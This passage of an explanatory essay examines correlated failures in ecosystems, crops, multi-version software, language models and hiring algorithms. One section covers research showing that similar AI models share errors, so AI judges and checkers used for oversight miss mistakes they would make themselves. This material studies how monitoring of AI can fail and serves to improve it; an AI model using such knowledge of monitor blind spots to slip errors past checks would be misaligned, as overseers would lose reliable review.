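and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1. Each species receives pushes from about SC others. Because these are as likely to be positive as negative, they partly cancel, and their combined strength grows only with the square root of their number. Once it exceeds the species' own tendency to return, disturbances circulate and grow.

For example, suppose the typical interaction has a strength of 0.3.

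| Species (S) | Connectance (C) | σ√(SC) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.67 | stable |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.95 | stable |
| 50 | 0.25 | 1.06 | unstable |
| 80 | 0.25 | 1.34 | unstable |
| 80 | 0.125 | 0.95 | stable |

Increasing the number of species from 40 to 50 destabilises the community, even though none of the interactions has become stronger. The larger community can regain stability if each species interacts with fewer others, which is one argument for modularity.

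The grassland results are compatible with May's criterion because May asked whether every species would return to its old level, while the Cedar Creek researchers measured the total growth of all species together. A total can hold steady while its parts fluctuate, and at Cedar Creek individual species did become less stable as the number of species rose. May had suggested in a 1973 book that whole ecosystems would be steadier than the populations within them, but Tilman recounts that ecologists overlooked the remark, and many considered diversity irrelevant to stability for the next two decades.

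This explanation doesn't cover every case. *Diversity Promotes Temporal Stability across Levels of Ecosystem Organization in Experimental Grasslands* reports an experiment in which diversity steadied individual populations as well as the total. May's assumption of random interactions also matters, because real food webs are not random. Mazzarisi and Smerlak (2024), in *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems*, modelled competing species and found that complexity destabilises the system if a species' effect on itself grows faster with population density than its effect on others, and stabilises it if the effect on others grows faster.

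In society, as in May's work, a new component brings connections as well as variety. A new bank, for instance, may hold different assets from the other banks, but it also borrows from and lends to them.

### Two crop failures

Seed companies produce hybrid corn by crossing two inbred lines, and they must stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves. Workers used to pull off the pollen-bearing tassels by hand. From the 1960s companies avoided this labour by using a trait called Texas cytoplasm, which makes a plant's pollen sterile and passes from mother plants to their offspring. By 1970, 85 to 90 percent of US corn carried it.

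That year a new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight spread through the crop, and plants with Texas cytoplasm were extremely vulnerable to it. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the loss at 15 percent of the national crop, worth $1 billion at the time. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) gives a figure of 16 percent, or about $8 billion in current terms.

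According to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*, the plant pathologist Art Hooker noted in the spring of 1970 that breeders used many different inbred lines, so the corn hybrids differed genetically. But these differences gave little protection against a fungus that exploited the one trait most of them shared. Researchers in Wisconsin had already seen a similar weakness to another disease, yellow leaf blight. The University of Wisconsin's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) reports that when they planted inbred lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm, only those with the Texas type were susceptible.

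*Reconsidering the Lessons* describes the epidemic as an unlucky result of a useful technology, rather than the reckless mistake by breeders and seed companies that it is usually considered. Luck did play a part, since an unusually warm, wet spring favoured the fungus. But Bruns notes that the new race had been discovered in the Philippines in 1961, so the danger was at least partly foreseeable.

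The epidemic lasted only one year. According to the American Phytopathological Society, scientists identified the cause and a possible solution while the disease was still spreading. The solution was to go back to seed without Texas cytoplasm, and breeders still had such seed. Two years later, the average US corn yield was 10 percent higher than ever before.

The corn blight destroyed more calories than were lost in the Irish potato famine of the 1840s, according to Sidik's *Next pandemic could strike crops not people*, but it caused no famine. Most American corn went to animals, and Americans had other food and the money to buy it. In Ireland, about a million of some 8.5 million people died, and at least another million emigrated.

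A water mould destroyed over a third of Ireland's potato crop in 1845 and most of the 1846 crop. The poor relied heavily on one variety, the Lumper, which farmers grew from pieces of tuber, so the plants were genetically almost identical. But few if any of the potatoes then grown in Europe could resist the new disease, so planting more varieties would probably have helped little, while growing and eating other crops would have helped much more.

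The poor had few crops besides potatoes because landlords and tenants had divided the land into tiny rented plots. Millions of people lived on these plots, where only potatoes yielded enough to feed a family, and many paid their rent with labour or by selling grain and pigs. Ireland kept exporting food during the famine, although by 1847 it was importing more grain than it exported. Many of the hungry could not afford to buy food.

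Uniform potatoes help explain why the crop failed, but not why a million people died. British policy made the disaster worse. In the summer of 1847 government soup kitchens were feeding about three million people a day, which shows that large-scale relief was possible. The government closed them that autumn and left the cost of relief to local Irish taxpayers, many of whom were close to ruin themselves. A new law also denied relief to anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre, so families had to choose between their land and food. The same blight ruined potato crops in Belgium, the Netherlands and Prussia, where far fewer people died.

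### Applying the analogy to institutions and software

Warnings about uniform technology often draw on biology. *Culture in the Code* says that diverse systems are more resilient "everywhere in nature", and extends the point to investment portfolios, teams, democracies and AI. The ecological evidence is more mixed than that, and it comes largely from grasslands, which work differently from institutions and software in several ways.

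The analogy applies only if the components face a shared threat that affects some designs and spares others. Malicious software that exploits a flaw in one operating system closely resembles the corn fungus, since it can't use that flaw on a computer running a different system. But a power cut stops both computers, as the flood stopped both pumps. Unlike a fungus, attackers can study several systems and choose the weakest. If breaking into any one of them is enough to steal the same data, running four different systems may give an attacker four chances.

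The survivors must also be able to take over the work of those that fail. When one grass dies back in a drought, its neighbours can use the water and light it leaves. A hospital whose records system has failed can't simply move its patients' data to a different system at another hospital, unless the two systems use compatible formats and the staff know both. Some institutions do such different work that they can't replace each other, as with a tax office and a water utility. Ecologists can also count a grassland as stable when one species replaces another, because they measure total growth. Measuring a banking system by its total deposits would miss the harm to people who lost their savings while the total stayed constant.

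The case for diversity is strongest when nobody can repair the whole system quickly. A prairie has no one to repair it, and corn breeders needed a cycle of seed production to replace the vulnerable plants, but a software company can sometimes correct every copy of a program within hours. Suppose ten hospitals use the same program, which fails at all of them at once every ten years and takes a day to repair. Together they lose ten hospital-days per decade. If each hospital instead has its own program, which fails once in ten years and takes a small local team ten days to repair, they lose a hundred. The separate programs cause ten times as much disruption, but if they fail at different times, patients can go to one of the other nine hospitals.

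## Whether different programs and AI models fail independently

The ten hospitals that run separate programs can take in each other's patients only if the programs fail at different times. Computer scientists have studied whether separately written programs fail at different times since the 1980s, because a safety method called multi-version programming depends on their doing so. In this method, several teams each write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions on each input, and the system accepts the answer that most versions give.

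Von Neumann's voting machines were identical, which works for parts that wear out at random. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that identical copies don't necessarily work for software, which fails because of faults in its design. The versions of a program therefore have to differ, but Ariane 5's two guidance computers ran the same one.

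Some designers adopted multi-version programming before anyone had properly tested whether the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson give several examples in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two programs, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the results differed. The paper also mentions a suggestion that engineers buy versions by mail order from hobbyists, on the grounds that voting would make up for the programs' faults.

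### The Knight-Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads radar data, checks 15 conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

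Knight and Leveson ran the resulting 27 programs on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed. When the students named the parts of the problem they had found hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

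Most of the students had only a few months of work experience, and they all worked on one problem, so the experiment does not show how strongly failures in professional software are correlated. Some advocates of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that the critics had misdescribed their work. However, the advocates could not easily prove that other programs fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. The tests would take too long, as they would for an airliner part that may fail only once in a billion hours.

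### Why people who never talk make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a mathematical reason to expect this result. Imagine all the programmers who might write a version, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose programs would fail on input x. If a project picks programmers at random and they work separately, then

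P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(two programs both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over the inputs the program receives in use, and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. If failures were independent, the chance that both programs fail would be (E[θ])². The actual chance is higher by the variance, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. In real problems, some inputs are almost always harder than others, so programs tend to fail together even if their programmers worked separately.

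In each row of the following table, a single program fails on 1 percent of inputs, but the difficulty is spread differently.

| Where the difficulty lies | Two programs both fail | The majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats 1% of programmers | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| One input in 10 defeats 10% of programmers, and the rest defeat nobody | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| One input in 50 defeats half of programmers, and the rest defeat nobody | 0.5% | 1% |
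| One input in 80 defeats 80% of programmers, and the rest defeat nobody | 0.8% | 1.12% |

When one input in 50 is hard, voting is no better than using a single program. When one in 80 is hard, voting is worse, because most programs get the hard inputs wrong and outvote the few that get them right. Adding more versions doesn't solve this, because it makes the vote almost certain to be wrong on inputs that more than half of programmers get wrong, and almost certain to be right only on inputs that fewer than half get wrong.

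*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends this kind of model to programs that improve through debugging. Testing makes each version more reliable, but it may also make the versions more alike.

### The experiment repeated with AI

Multi-version programming remained rare partly because paying several teams to write the same program is expensive, but AI has made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 23 language models, which ran in five agent systems and wrote in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

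Of these 48 programs, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Among the 13 Pascal programs, this happened on 419 inputs, compared with fewer than three expected.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three given points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger if the points lie almost in a line. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' models. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages that Ron and colleagues could compare, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

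Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. These averages are misleading because the median was zero in both cases. One bad program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures, and the two other members of its group could usually outvote it. Voting was much less effective against the shared mistake. Groups that failed did so about 416 times on average and never more than 419 times, which suggests that nearly all of them contained at least two programs with the same fault.

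A single specification is a narrow test of whether programs fail independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. It excludes programs that failed basic tests and problems that nearly all models solved or nearly all failed. On ordinary inputs, about 66 percent of pairs of faulty programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values, about 72 percent did.

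Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the share was only 24 percent. Mixing programming languages helped a little, and varying the prompt hardly helped. The most reliable pair of models reached 97 percent, compared with 98 percent for the better of the two on its own.

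Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 of the faulty programs and found that different symptoms often had the same cause. For example, one task was to work out which values on a grid were connected. The 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of its layout. The twelve models did not include the largest ones available, so the size of the gain may differ for newer models.

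### How often language models choose the same wrong answer

Outside programming, most evidence about correlated errors comes from multiple-choice tests, which are easy to score. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 percent on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13 and 33 percent of the time, respectively.

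Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But this doesn't explain why some pairs of models agreed more than others. Agreement on errors was higher between models that came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those similarities. Two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

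Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right, so a fair measure of similarity has to remove this effect. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed one called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right 64 percent of the time and would choose the same wrong answer about 1.3 percent of the time, so chance agreement is about 65.3 percent. If they actually agree 80 percent of the time, κ is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure uses the probability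 each model gives to every option, so it also reflects differences in confidence.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. Errors were more similar in the more accurate bands, which suggests that better models may be worse at catching one another's mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite with code, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, so there is currently no general rule that errors become more alike as models improve. The results may differ partly because weak programming models share basic mistakes that strong ones avoid, while multiple-choice tests measure whether models choose the same wrong option.

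Correlated errors also distort how models grade one another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model 67 percent. On a test with known answers, the small Qwen model was right 41 percent of the time and the Llama model 51 percent.

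### Voting on questions of Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. The best model scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

The majority vote scored lower than the best model partly because ten of the 15 models scored below 0.8. It still beat eleven of the models and scored well above their average of about 0.75, so it would help somebody who didn't know which model to trust. But correlated errors made the vote much less accurate. If the 15 models had erred independently, a majority would have been right about 98 percent of the time.

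Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer but that voting can't recover it. This figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because with four options per question, 15 random guesses would include at least one correct answer 98.7 percent of the time.

### Whether hard questions explain the overlap

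The mathematics of Eckhardt and Lee suggests that, in all these results, models may fail together because some questions are hard for everyone, not because the models share training data or a hidden defect. Zinner (2026) tested this in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, using the answers of 395 models to 27,842 questions. The median CAPA score between pairs of models was 0.498, which is high.

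Zinner then fitted a standard model from educational testing, which estimates an ability for each test-taker and two properties for each question:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − d)))

Here s is the language model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The formula predicts that a weak model and a strong one may both miss a question with a high d, even with no special link between them. After Zinner removed the failures that the formula predicts, the median correlation between models was −0.018, or practically zero.

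A second test of ten models on 1,500 new questions did find a small link (0.068) between models from different families. In both tests, the groups of models that failed together had almost no relation to which companies made them. Zinner warns that this does not make the company irrelevant. In the larger test, only about 4 percent of the possible pairs shared enough answers to compare.

Goel and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded that question difficulty does not explain why more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted questions by the proportion of models that answered them correctly, and found that models were about equally similar at every level of difficulty, with similarity rising only slightly on the hardest questions.

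These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Zinner asked how much joint failure remains on average after allowing for difficulty, while Goel and colleagues asked whether difficulty explains why models become more similar as they become more capable. Zinner's adjustment also considers only whether each answer is right or wrong, whereas Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, also counts whether two models prefer the same wrong answer. Two models could miss a question because it is hard and still have a shared reason for choosing the same wrong option.

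Both studies also estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model had learned the same false claim from a popular website, they would all miss a question about it, and the analysis would classify the question as hard, although a person who had never seen the website might find it easy. Zinner's result therefore rules out a large average link beyond what measured difficulty explains, but it can't show where that difficulty comes from. An independent measure, such as how often human experts miss each question, would help to separate questions that are hard in themselves from questions that models miss because they learned the same error.

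### Accuracy and correlation

Even when errors are correlated, a different model may not be the best second opinion, because it may also be a less accurate one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that check the same claims. If the two models wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, then

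P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is what independence would give, and the second is what correlation adds. Gorbett and colleagues applied this formula to 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

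One paper concludes that a checker's accuracy matters more than its family. This holds for checkers that make many mistakes but, according to the formula, not for reliable ones.

| Error rate of each checker | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong if ρ = 0.36 | Both wrong if ρ = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.37% | 0.27% |

Checkers that are each wrong 20 percent of the time would often be wrong together even if they were independent. When each is wrong only 1 percent of the time, they are wrong together 37 times as often as independent checkers would be, so nearly all their joint errors come from correlation. Accuracy still matters, but correlation becomes more important in systems that have to be very reliable.

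Adding more checkers helps less when their errors are correlated, just as adding species to a grassland helps less when the species are correlated. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli (2026) in which nine leading AI judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

### What shared difficulty means for backups

A backup matters only when the main system has failed, and the main system fails mostly on hard inputs. Suppose again that one input in 50 causes half of all programs to fail, and the other inputs cause no failures. A backup program then fails on 1 percent of all inputs, but on 50 percent of those where the main program has failed. After a perfect adjustment for difficulty, the two programs' failures would be uncorrelated, yet the programs would still fail together 50 times as often as independent programs with the same error rate.

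Zinner's result is no reassurance to anyone who relies on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, but it does change the remedy. If two models fail together because they share a base model or training data, replacing one with a differently trained model should help. If they fail because the question is hard for language models in general, adding more models will help little, and it is better to improve accuracy on the hard cases, make the task easier or clarify the instructions. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, for instance, some programs failed because the specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles, and clearer wording could have prevented this without extra versions.

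Another remedy is a check that finds different inputs hard. If programs come from two methods, A and B, with difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. It can also be zero or, unlike a variance, negative, so two sufficiently different methods can fail together less often than independent ones. For example, a language model may be more likely to make a mistake on a long multiplication than on a short one, while a calculator does both equally well. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, changing the model, agent system and programming language did not create enough difference of this kind.

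Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends adding human review and rule-based checks to AI reviewers. However, people and AI may make similar mistakes. Ron and colleagues note that the faults shared by the students' programs in the 1986 experiment were mainly in geometric calculations, where most of the AI programs also went wrong. A rule-based check avoids some of the difficulty of finding an answer if it tests the answer directly, for example by measuring whether all three points lie inside the proposed circle.

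Models can also fail together because they receive the same bad input. In a stress test, Zinner found that severely conflicting instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as common, but the test did not measure how often such conflicts occur in practice. The effect of giving models the same false evidence was less certain. Zinner had also predicted that using different sources of evidence would make the models' failures more independent than replacing one model service with another would, but two tests contradicted this.

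Even an imperfect second model can be useful if disagreement between the models triggers a safe response, as with the railway signals that turned red. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, disagreement exposed about two fifths of the more accurate checker's mistakes. Both checkers made the other three fifths, so comparing their answers did not reveal those mistakes.

Some of these silent errors show up if the checkers also judge the opposite claim. A model that agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is true. If two models each accept both claims, they share a mistake. But this test can't expose two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers look the same as agreement on the truth.

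## When many decision-makers use the same algorithm

An organisation that wants a second model to catch the first one's mistakes has a reason to choose one that errs differently, but separate organisations have less reason to care whether their models differ. Each wants the most accurate tool, and if they all choose the same one, they also get the same mistakes. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, and their usual example is hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90 percent of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. In 2023, over 60 of the 100 largest US companies used a single vendor, HireVue.

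### Kleinberg and Raghavan's result

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without an unexpected shock. Critics of monoculture often have such a shock in mind when they compare it with a uniform crop, which does well until a new disease arrives. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Every applicant has a true value, which is the same for both firms but which neither can observe. A firm can rank the applicants with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every firm that uses it the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

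Suppose there are three applicants, one excellent and two equally mediocre. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the excellent applicant first 50 percent of the time, second 25 percent and last 25 percent. The algorithm's figures are 60, 20 and 20 percent.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list. They miss the excellent applicant only when that person is ranked last, which happens 20 percent of the time, so one of them hires the excellent applicant 80 percent of the time. If each firm uses its own evaluators, the firm that goes first misses the excellent applicant half the time. The other firm then chooses between the excellent applicant and one mediocre one, and its separate ranking gets this wrong 37.5 percent of the time. Both firms miss the excellent applicant 0.5 × 0.375 = 18.75 percent of the time, so one of them hires that person 81.25 percent of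 the time.

The two weaker evaluators do slightly better together because one can make up for the other's mistake. But neither firm has a reason to keep its own evaluator, given its chances of hiring the excellent applicant.

| | Competitor uses its own evaluator | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40% |

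A firm improves its chances by using the algorithm, whatever its competitor does. Both firms therefore adopt it and end up with 40 percent instead of 40.6. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this with Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road makes every driver's journey longer.

The algorithm does this harm only if it ranks the excellent applicant first between about 56 percent and 62.5 percent of the time (and is equally likely to put that person second or last otherwise). Below that range, one firm does better by keeping its own evaluator, so the firms don't all use the algorithm. Above it, the algorithm's accuracy makes up for the lost independence.

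The general proof needs two conditions. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either list is still better, on average, than the second person on that list. A committee that has hired its first choice would then do better to make a new, independent ranking of the remaining applicants than to hire the runner-up. The other condition is that a firm hiring second does better, on average, when its competitor used a less accurate ranking, because that competitor leaves better applicants to choose from. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt and that will lower the total value of the people they hire.

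These conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings in which rankings that put more pairs of applicants in the wrong order are less likely. They fail in some other models. In one, sharing a ranking does the firms no harm, and in a case with 15 applicants a firm does better by copying its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated are also small. In an example with three applicants, the firms lose about 4 percent of the value they would have had with their own evaluators. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire is 0.551 instead of 0.552. A loss this small would be hard to notice, since it is constant and no crisis draws attention to it.

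Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, calculated how large the loss can get with any number of firms and any number of shared or private sources of advice. Once no firm can gain by switching sources, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best total that any choice of sources could achieve. This assumes that no hire has negative value and that every source is at least as likely to rank two applicants correctly as incorrectly. A source with a systematic prejudice may not meet the second condition, and the loss can be arbitrarily large if there is no limit on how far sources can violate it.

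### Rejection by every employer

A more common objection to monoculture is that an applicant whom a widely used algorithm rates badly may lose every opportunity of the same kind. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman raised this concern in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They consider such exclusion wrong even if the people excluded share no race, sex or similar characteristic.

A firm's error rate doesn't show whether other firms are rejecting the same people. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of three companies that consider the same ten excellent candidates and each wrongly reject two. If all three reject the same two, those candidates get no offers. If each company rejects a different two, everyone gets at least two offers, although each company's error rate is still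 20 percent.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure that separates this effect from ordinary inaccuracy:

Homogenization = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

Independent systems would score 1 on this measure. In the experiments, systems that shared training data reliably scored higher. Building systems on the same foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to many tasks) had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

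Toups and colleagues examined nine commercial systems that recognise speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken digits, three systems failed on 22, 26 and 47 percent of the recordings. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7 percent of the recordings, but they did so on 12.9 percent, nearly five times as many. Updates rarely helped the people whom every system failed. Only about 10 percent of a system's improvements were on cases that both of its rivals got wrong, although such cases made up 27 percent of those it could have improved on. The study did not adjust for the difficulty of each case, and hard cases can make even unconnected systems fail together. It also found that dermatologists succeeded and failed on the same cases more often than diagnostic models did, so replacing people with several algorithms does not always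 make outcomes more uniform.

The largest field study, by Bommasani and colleagues, covers about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used the vendor pymetrics, which has applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to recognise people who played like the employer's current staff. The models rejected 42 percent of applications on average, and the researchers assume that employers very rarely consider rejected applicants further.

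Of the people who applied for four positions, the models rejected 10 percent for all four. Of those who applied for ten, the models rejected 4 percent for all ten. If each application had carried an independent 42 percent chance of rejection, these figures would have been about 3 percent and 0.02 percent. The researchers' baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also well below the observed figures.

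For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. Repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if the firms had decided independently. But this comparison is weaker than it looks, because the economists designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would be rejected repeatedly even if employers decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, so they could not tell how many of the rejections were mistakes.

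Some of the correlation also came from shared data. Pymetrics kept a person's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so one poor performance could count against an applicant for most of a year, even with differently trained models. Still, when the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant passed at least 52. An applicant would have had to apply for 25 suitable positions to lower the chance of failing everywhere to below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

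Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. In a hiring simulation from their work on correlated errors, Kim and colleagues had each firm interview the top quarter of applicants for a job. If 20 firms each chose a quarter at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When the 20 firms used different language models, about 20 percent got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job.

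### Hedden and Raghavan's reply

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan (who also co-wrote the 2021 result) answer that these studies should count jobs instead of rejections. If firms have 90 jobs to fill and 100 people want them, ten people will end up without one, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Even if the firms share a ranking, someone rejected by one can be hired by another, because once the first firm hires the top candidate, the second candidate is at the top of the list for the next firm. Separate algorithms would leave fewer people without work only if they created more jobs, and there is no evidence that they do.

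*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) had made the same point with a model of many firms, each with a fixed number of places. When firms share an algorithm, they lower the score they require until their places are full. Anyone who meets the required score at one firm meets it at all of them and can take their favourite job, so successful applicants are better off on average than when firms evaluate them separately. Extra applications also bring no advantage, which helps people who can't submit many. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, submitting 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job if firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used one language model.

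Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared algorithm puts whole groups at greater risk. A shared algorithm would leave out a group of ten in the example above only by ranking all of them at the bottom. Separate algorithms could leave out the same group without ranking its members last, because a person could come second on all 90 lists and still get no job if a different person came first on each. If the rankings are random, every group faces the same risk under both systems. Sharing an algorithm is worse if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group. If none is, separate algorithms are worse, because they can still leave out a whole group by chance.

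Which of these cases is realistic depends on how much bias varies between employers. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues cite evidence that 21 percent of firms accounted for 46 percent of the racial bias in interview decisions. When bias is that uneven, an applicant can find fairer treatment at another firm. If every firm used the same biased algorithm, there would be no fairer firm to turn to, though a fair shared algorithm would remove the worst employers' bias.

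Hedden and Raghavan argue that a single algorithm is also easier to audit, because hiring outcomes follow directly from one ranking. The pymetrics study partly supports this, since researchers could check 1,746 positions using one vendor's records. US guidelines treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four fifths of the highest group's. Across all positions combined, Black applicants' rate was 90 percent of White applicants', which passes. But when the researchers examined each position separately, Black applicants' rate was below four fifths of the highest group's by a statistically significant margin in about 11 percent of them. An audit of only the combined figures would have missed this, and the researchers could do their audit only because the vendor agreed to share its data.

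Another version of the objection is that a shared algorithm might exclude the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms can do this too. Suppose one firm ranks three applicants A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its top choice. B gets no job, and still gets none if both firms reverse their rankings. The example shows that separate algorithms don't guarantee turnover, but it doesn't show how often either arrangement excludes the same people in practice. Shared systems can make exclusion last when vendors store and reuse test results, as pymetrics did.

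The reply works best where the number of places is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to college admissions and, roughly, to lending, but leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. The reply doesn't apply to the speech systems that Toups and colleagues tested. When every system misunderstands one person's accent, nobody else gets a working system as a result, so the total number of people without one rises.

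### What separate algorithms learn

Hedden and Raghavan concede that separate algorithms can gather more information. In Peng and Garg's model, a firm's score for an applicant is the applicant's true value plus a random error. Suppose Alice is better than Bob, but a single evaluation ranks Bob higher a quarter of the time. With many separate evaluations, each applicant needs only one score above the bar, so Bob can get a job when Alice doesn't only if his best score beats hers. As the number of firms grows, the chance of that happening falls towards zero. Together, the firms hire almost exactly the best applicants, though each one judges badly. A shared algorithm makes the same proportion of mistakes however many firms use it.

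This holds only if large errors are rare enough (the probability of an error must fall faster than exponentially with its size). If very large errors are common, an applicant's best score mostly reflects luck. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work by Peng and Garg showing that, with such errors and many firms, separate evaluations become no better than a lottery. Applicants also get fewer independent chances than there are firms if evaluators share prejudices or read the same résumés.

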